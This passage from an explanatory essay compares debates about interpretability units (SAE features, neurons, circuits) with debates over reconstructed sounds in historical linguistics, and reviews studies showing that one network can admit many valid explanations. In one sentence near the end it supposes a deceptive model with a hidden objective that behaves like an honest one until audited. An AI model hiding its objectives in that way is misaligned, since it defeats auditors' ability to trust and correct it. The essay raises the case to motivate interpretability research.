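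Few neurons in Goodfire's model matter at any one time. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations for each token increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The share in Goodfire's model also rises from about 8% to about 18% if one counts the expert that is always active, which the original test left alone. Explaining a single prediction could therefore require a very large number of neurons, even though this does not make individual neurons harder to interpret.

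Anthropic researchers reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron in a feed-forward block always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for Saint John, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what activates it. In the cases the researchers sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

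They also revisited the observation that facts seem to be spread across many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

Neurons also perform well on the tests that had favoured SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a network by its neurons was as sparse as describing it by SAE entries. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar claim about how readable feed-forward blocks are. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap steered models with neurons about as well as with trained methods. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that SAE entries,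 rather than neurons, are the network's own units.

### What remains of superposition?

The new evidence mainly undermines superposition as the reason neurons look polysemantic. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons' directions must still overlap, whether or not the network has more features than neurons. Its 36,864 feed-forward neurons all write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, and at most 768 directions can be perpendicular in that space.

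Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of feed-forward blocks, because the residual stream has much more need for it and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This is an argument about what networks ought to learn rather than a measurement, but it fits both the toy models and the readable neurons. It also narrows the purpose of SAEs, which may help separate overlapping signals in the residual stream even if nobody needs them to interpret neurons.

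Historical linguists made a similar mistake with the thorn clusters when they proposed the wrong cause for a real correspondence. The mixed neurons of Inception v1 were also real, and superposition was a reasonable hypothesis about them, especially after the toy models showed that it was possible.

### Existence, number, boundaries and labels

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it or missing | Result |
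|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: an entry's direction carries information that affects the output | Interventions such as the Golden Gate Bridge | A nearby direction could have much the same effect | Strongly supported for entries that researchers have tested this way |
| Existence: the entries are the network's own units | Some entries recur in every run | Only 30–42% shared by two TopK dictionaries; neurons steer about as well | Unconfirmed |
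| Number: the dictionary lists all the features | Larger dictionaries find information that smaller ones miss | The researcher chooses the size, and some error always remains | Unconfirmed |
| Boundaries: each entry is one indivisible feature | Many entries have a single clear description | Base64 splits into three; "Einstein" breaks into parts | Contradicted as a general claim |
| Labels: the description matches what the entry responds to | Average score of 0.72; successful interventions | Readable entries also appear in random networks | Partly supported, and better for some entries than others |
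| Cause: superposition makes neurons polysemantic | Toy models; necessary overlap in the residual stream | Readable neurons; no confirmed circuit in Inception v1 | Possible, but doubtful as the main cause |

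## What if two accounts of the hidden structure fit the same evidence?

Linguists have long disagreed about whether a reconstructed sound is something people once pronounced or only a way of summarising the evidence. Antoine Meillet took the second view in his handbook of comparative Indo-European linguistics. Sanskrit *dh*, Greek *th*, Armenian *d* and Germanic *d* correspond regularly, so linguists can agree to write *\*dh* for the set. Meillet concluded that reconstructions are "nothing but signs by which we summarise correspondences" (translated by Lass, 2017, in *Reality in a soft science*). He thought that nobody could recover how speakers pronounced Proto-Indo-European, and that linguists had only a system of relations among known languages. Kuryłowicz took a similar position in 1964, when he wrote that speculation about physiology missed the linguistic part of a sound change, which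 was the shift in how a language's sounds related to each other.

Lass replies that a sound change makes no sense unless something pronounceable changed. English *heart* and Latin *cord-* come from a root that began with *k*. In the ancestor of the Germanic languages, this *k* became a sound like the *ch* of *loch*, which later became *h* in English. Each step is a claim about how people spoke. If reconstructed sounds only had to differ from each other, a linguist could call two of them @ and & and write that @ became &, but that history would have no real content. Lass also points out that linguists who compare Sanskrit *pitar-*, Latin *pater* and Old English *fæder* always reconstruct a first consonant made with the lips, a detail they could hardly get from the relations between sounds alone.

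Meillet could answer that the steps from *k* to *h* are also part of the notation. Lass's best evidence is a case where phonetics led to a prediction. German *Nacht*, "night", has a *ch* that most English speakers no longer pronounce in *night*. Consonants like *k* usually weaken to *ch* and then to *h* before they vanish, so English should have gone through a stage with *h*. English phoneticians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries did record an *h* in such words, alongside pronunciations with no consonant. Someone with only a list of correspondences between German and modern English would have no reason to expect that *h*.

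### Were the laryngeals only notation?

The laryngeals support Meillet's view about as well as any example could. By 1880 Møller had worked out where all three fit in the system, almost fifty years before anyone had good evidence of how any of them sounded. Linguists still derive *stā-*, "stand", from *\*steh₂-* without having settled whether h₂ was a stop or a fricative.

However, Meillet's view doesn't explain why Hittite was such good evidence. If A is shorthand for "Greek *ā* or *a*, Sanskrit *ā* or *i*", then Hittite ḫ is one more entry in the list, and any other letter would have fit equally well. But if A was a sound, it might have survived somewhere, and linguists knew where in the word to look. Cuny's argument that A was a consonant also depends on pronunciation, because it assumes that speakers use *r* in place of a vowel between two consonants. Lass notes the irony that Kuryłowicz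 relied partly on a phonetic interpretation of Hittite spelling but later wanted to keep phonetics out of linguistics.

Lass offers a test for whether a reconstruction is real. If a trained phonetician could travel back and hear the sound, the linguist's symbol should be a reasonable way to write it. For h₂ the phonetician would probably write some consonant made at the back of the mouth, so the reconstruction passes, if only roughly. Nobody can say with much confidence what the phonetician would write for h₁. We can therefore use h₁ to show where a sound stood and how it affected its neighbours, but it tells us almost nothing about the sound itself, which is close to how Meillet saw all reconstructions.

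Evidence from a newly discovered language can decide between two such accounts, as Hittite did between A as a consonant and A as a weak vowel. Linguists can also use typology, which compares languages to find which sounds and changes are common. Lass quotes David Anthony and Don Ringe, who argue that past languages must have fallen within the range of languages observable today, unless there is evidence that conditions were different. Typology is weaker evidence because it shows only what is usual, and Lass half-jokingly admits that the "observed" languages are the ones he happens to know.

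### Is a feature a thing in the network?

Interpretability researchers face the same question, and they use the word "feature" in several ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and parts of a circuit (a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour) among the things called features. It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* reports that, when asked to define features, researchers tend to call them the basic units of the algorithm a network implements. It objects that there may be no single algorithm the network truly implements.

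*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a vehicle and its content, which researchers often call by the same name. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries information, such as the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the first section's toy layer. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as the fact that a sentence is in German. Researchers can then ask separately whether the direction's function is to represent German and whether the direction is the right unit to single out.

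Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists explain an animal by its organs, its cells or the molecules inside them, and none of these levels is the only real mechanism. A neuron's firing can be treated as a simple event or explained by ion channels opening and closing. Similarly, when an entry in a small dictionary splits into several in a larger one, researchers may be seeing the same structure at two levels of detail. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

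This is a good answer to some of the puzzles about sparse autoencoders, but it works only when both descriptions can be true, as with descriptions of an organ and of its cells. If one account has a neuron computing "and" and another has the same neuron computing "or", they cannot both be right, whatever purpose each is used for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a more realist view. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts their requirement that explanations be "ontic", meaning that they must refer to things really in the network. It also holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. Meillet could accept compression as a criterion, since a reconstruction compresses correspondences whether or not anyone ever pronounced it. It is therefore the ontic requirement that makes the view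 realist.

Realists in the philosophy of science often argue that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it described did not exist. The argument is persuasive when only one theory succeeds, but much less so when many incompatible theories succeed equally well.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes a middle position on grammar, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". On this view, a linguistic theory can describe something real about how people or language models use language, even if no circuit in the brain or the network corresponds to it. Similarly, beliefs and desires help to explain what people do, although their basis in the brain is very complicated. This view makes it easier to call a feature real, but it doesn't settle which of two rival mechanisms a network uses, and the paper expresses doubt that research will give clean answers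 about that.

A researcher can also believe that some features are real without believing that all of them are. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes this distinction for features represented as directions.

### How many explanations can one network have?

A toy network shows how two accounts can fit the same activations. It receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It has two hidden neurons:

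p = a + b

q = 2a + 2b − 1, with a negative result replaced by zero

The output is 3p − 2q, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One researcher sets the threshold for *p* between 0 and 1, and the threshold for *q* between 1 and 3. Then *p* means "at least one input is 1", *q* means "both are 1", and the network's output is "*p* but not *q*". Another researcher sets the thresholds the other way round, so that *p* means "both", *q* means "at least one", and the output is "*q* but not *p*". Both accounts give the right output for every input and fit every activation in the table.

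We can test the two readings by running the network on 0 and 1 but setting *p* to 2, the value it has when both inputs are 1. On the first reading, *p* still means "at least one", so the answer should stay 1. On the second, *p* now means "both", so the answer should become 0. The actual output is (3 × 2) − (2 × 1) = 4, which counts as 1, so the first reading is correct.

Interventions do not always rule out all but one account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. They used the two common strategies in interpretability research.

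The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that agreed with the activations at every step. They found 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

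In the second strategy, researchers choose an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR and tested possible locations for each with interventions like the one above. A location passed only if every intervention had the effect expected from the algorithm. They found 159 such locations, with at least one for each algorithm, so even perfect intervention results did not establish which algorithm the network used or where.

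Other networks had the same problem, and it got worse as they got wider. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful locations rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one successful location.

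Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations, probably because a network that has to learn more has less spare capacity. This is somewhat encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

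Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They think it more promising to require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter. A circuit that still works after everything else has been deleted may not be what the full network relies on.

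Another reply is that XOR is a poor test, because it has only four possible inputs and a network can store the answers in many ways. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone needs to show that the problem disappears at scale. That seems fair, since their results show that the usual criteria can fail to pick out one explanation, but give little idea of how often this happens in practice.

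### Two algorithms for combining permutations

Researchers have had this kind of dispute over networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation of five items is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. Doing one rearrangement and then another always gives one of the same 120, so together they form a group in the mathematical sense. The network receives two permutations and must output the result of combining them.

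Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices gives the same result as combining the elements. The hours on a clock are a simpler group. Moving the hand forward by 5 hours is a rotation of 150°, and by 9 hours a rotation of 270°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 hours. To find the answer, the network could undo each possible result in turn and see how close it gets to no rotation at all. If the remaining angle is θ, the sum of the diagonal entries of the rotation matrix is

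2 cos θ

This gives 2 hours the maximum score of 2, 3 hours about 1.73, and 8 hours −2. The algorithm works the same way for five items, with larger matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for their algorithm. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The tables that converted permutations into activations could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17, the number needed for those two representations. The researchers could also extract the product matrix from the hidden layer, and removing everything that the algorithm treated as noise did not harm the network's performance.

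In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron's input took only a few distinct values, because the neuron sorted permutations into sets called cosets. For example, one coset contains every permutation that moves the first item to position 3.

Suppose a neuron has to detect whether the combined rearrangement moves the first item to place 5. This happens if the first permutation moves it to some place *k* and the second moves whatever is in place *k* to place 5. The neuron adds one number from each permutation:

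| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation moves item 1 to place k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second permutation moves the item in place k to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the two places match, the numbers cancel. If the first permutation moves the item to place 2 but the second takes its item from place 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron's positive output shows that the item did not reach place 5. If the places are swapped, the sum is −4. The network turns this into zero, so it needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each item and place, are enough to identify the permutation.

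This account predicted that one neuron could do the work of two if the network kept the size of a negative sum instead of replacing it with zero. When Stander and colleagues made that change without retraining, the network's accuracy was perfect and its already tiny error shrank. Reversing the signs of both permutations' numbers also did no harm, but reversing them for only one permutation reduced accuracy to zero.

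They also argued that cosets explained most of their rivals' evidence. A network that counts how many cosets a candidate answer shares with the right one will produce scores that correlate with those from matrix multiplication. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in one very simple case that records only whether a permutation is odd or even.

### What could each explanation prove?

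Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. An equilateral triangle illustrates how this is possible. Any rotation or reflection that leaves the triangle looking the same can be described either as a matrix or as a rearrangement of the three corners. For five items, the corresponding figure has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues showed that a neuron's numbers fit both earlier descriptions exactly when they come from a ρ-set, their name for a set of points that the matrices rearrange in this way.

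The earlier explanations were incomplete because neither explained precisely how the neurons worked together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the network carried out the step that multiplied the matrices. Stander and colleagues explained when a neuron's two inputs would cancel, but many other sets of numbers would cancel in the same cases and still give wrong answers in other cases.

Wu and colleagues measured how much an explanation left out by the accuracy they could prove with it. They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeded its other scores. Then they calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead was larger than the possible difference, the real network had to be right too. The share of inputs for which this was true was a guaranteed minimum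 for the real network's accuracy.

Testing all 14,400 pairs of permutations took 2.2 seconds on average and gave a network's exact accuracy, but it required no understanding of how the network worked. The proof based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. The proof based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network, although the networks were almost perfect.

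A guarantee of 0% does not show that an explanation is false. The neurons sort permutations into cosets, and a cleverer proof might have made more use of this. A high guarantee is much better evidence for an explanation, because an explanation that left out something important would be unlikely to produce one.

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network. They knew the coset explanation could not fit this network, yet the results went in the same direction as the originals. The original results were therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation, although different results could have been strong evidence against it.

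The ρ-set explanation also accounted for something it was not designed to explain. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest ρ-set has 5 points for the first and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

But Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. In most of the others, they found specific departures from the explanation, such as missing combinations of points. All the networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so the team might not have noticed that half of them worked differently if they hadn't attempted a proof.

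Later work has mostly strengthened the case that the two accounts are compatible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reconciles several accounts of how networks do clock-style addition by using approximate cosets, whose members behave similarly rather than identically. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, one that cannot be split into smaller ones. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved for a related task that networks learn these representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. These proofs explain why Chughtai and colleagues kept finding representations, but they cover simplified networks, such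 as ones whose neurons square their inputs.

Unfamiliar inputs could not have helped tell the two algorithms apart here, because a network for five items has only 14,400 possible inputs and both algorithms give the right answer for all of them. Unfamiliar inputs are more useful in larger models. Williams and colleagues recommend careful studies of edge cases and of how a model's performance breaks down, since different algorithms may make different mistakes. Such studies take less work than a proof, which nobody can yet produce for a whole language model.

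### When does it matter which account is right?

Sometimes it doesn't matter which account is right. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe the world differently but predict the same results. A linguist who wants to show that Greek *statos* and Sanskrit *sthita-* come from the same form can write h₂ without deciding how it sounded. If an engineer only wants a model to mention a bridge more often, it makes little difference whether a dictionary entry is one of the network's own units or just points in a similar direction.

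The choice between them matters when they have different consequences for the intended use. Møller compared PIE laryngeals with the throat consonants of Semitic languages, so he needed to know what the sounds were like. An auditor checking a model for a hidden objective also needs more than an account of its past behaviour, because an honest model and a deceptive one may have behaved identically so far.

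Official audits are a clear case, because two competent auditors should reach the same conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and a provider might want to use a circuit as evidence. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much a statement based on a circuit would depend on the analyst's choices. The study used a standard task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices, such as how to disable parts of the network and how to measure the effect, using only settings from published work. A fixed set of rules then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour arose and how many parts were involved.

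Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. The most common one, in 41.1% of cases, attributed the behaviour to many parts in the early layers. The next, in 28.5%, attributed it to a few parts in the late layers. Adding up the squares of all nine statements' shares gives the chance that two analysts with randomly chosen settings would agree, so the chance that they would disagree is

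1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + …) ≈ 0.73

Mahale found almost no correlation in how the circuits behaved, so they were different mechanisms rather than several descriptions of the same one. But the circuits were not arbitrary. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits.

The 73% figure depends partly on which settings produced a circuit, since one measure of success accounted for about half of those that did. The study also covers only one small model and one task. The choice of measure was the most influential of the seven choices, but two analysts who used the same measure would still disagree 59% of the time.
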